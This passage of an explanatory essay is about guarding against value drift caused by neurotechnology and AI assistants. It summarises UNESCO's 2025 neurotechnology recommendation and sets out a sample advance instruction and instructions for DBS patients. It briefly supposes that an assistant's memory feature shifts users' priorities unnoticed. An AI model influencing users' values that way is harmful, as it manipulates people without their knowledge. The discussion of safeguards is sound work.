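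The company should act on evidence about groups. If a randomised trial shows that a memory feature shifts users' priorities, the company can warn everyone and make the feature easy to turn off. It should not try to steer individual users back to their recorded baselines, because that would treat their old values as correct and add a second hidden influence.

### What the UNESCO recommendation covers

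International rules on these questions are recent and leave most of the detail to governments. On 11 November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which is not legally binding. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, the Recommendation's principles include that people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, and that their consent must be free and informed.

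The Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO summarise several provisions that bear on value drift:

- Governments should guard against manipulation, especially by devices that exploit the brain's dopamine reward system (paragraphs 132 and 138).
- Consumer devices should have simple ways to opt out (paragraph 139).
- Governments should address the ethical questions raised by nudging, recommender systems and closed-loop environments (paragraph 140), which presumably include systems that adapt to a user's brain signals.
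- At work, use should be strictly voluntary, with consultation beforehand and the right to opt out at any time (paragraph 124).

These provisions clearly apply to brain stimulators and to headsets that record brain activity. They also cover other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and heart rate. An AI assistant that only exchanges text probably falls outside the definition of neurotechnology because it does not interact directly with the nervous system. It may still influence its user more than a headset does. A right to opt out would also do little for someone who has changed without noticing and sees no reason to use it.

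### What advance instructions should say

An advance instruction for value drift should be specific enough for another person to follow. "Do not let me change" would be useless, because Nora would not want to prevent every change, and Ruth could not tell which ones she meant. It should name the changes that would worry her, the ones she would welcome, and what others may do about them. Before she opens her account with the assistant, Nora might write:

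- **Changes I would welcome:** "I may become more ambitious. That alone is no reason for concern."
- **Changes to ask me about:** "Ask me why if I cancel on friends for work three times in two months, or stop telling Ruth about decisions that affect the family."
- **Who may see what:** "Ruth may see my scores after an alarm, but not my page of reasons unless I show it to her."
- **What I agree to try:** "After two separate alarms, I will turn off the assistant's memory for eight weeks and repeat the full set of measures."
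- **If I refuse:** "Ruth should read this page to me once and ask for my reasons. After that, the decision is mine."
- **If I cannot decide:** "If a doctor finds that I lack capacity, Ruth speaks for me and may suspend the account."
- **Changing this page:** "I can cancel it at any time, but I ask myself to wait two weeks first and to write down why. It expires after two years unless I renew it."

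The first entry keeps the page from locking in her old priorities, and the expiry date makes her reconsider the page. The two-week wait is the weakest part, because nobody can enforce it. If Nora's values had drifted, she might cancel the page the same afternoon. The dated copy in her archive would still let her compare her reasons for cancelling the page with her reasons for writing it.

Such a page also needs a witness, so Nora should discuss it with Ruth before signing. Ruth can then say whether she is willing to take on the role it gives her and whether she understands the examples as Nora does. Nora should write the page without the assistant's help. She would need legal advice on the parts about incapacity, because the formal requirements for appointing someone to speak for her depend on where she lives.

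Patients awaiting DBS should add instructions about the device. They can say whether they want doctors to ask them about major decisions with the stimulation both on and off, and which answer should count if the two differ. They can also say how much loss of movement they would accept to avoid mania, or vice versa. If the implant is experimental, they should find out before surgery who will pay for its batteries and repairs after the trial ends, because being allowed to keep it is of little use if nobody will maintain it.
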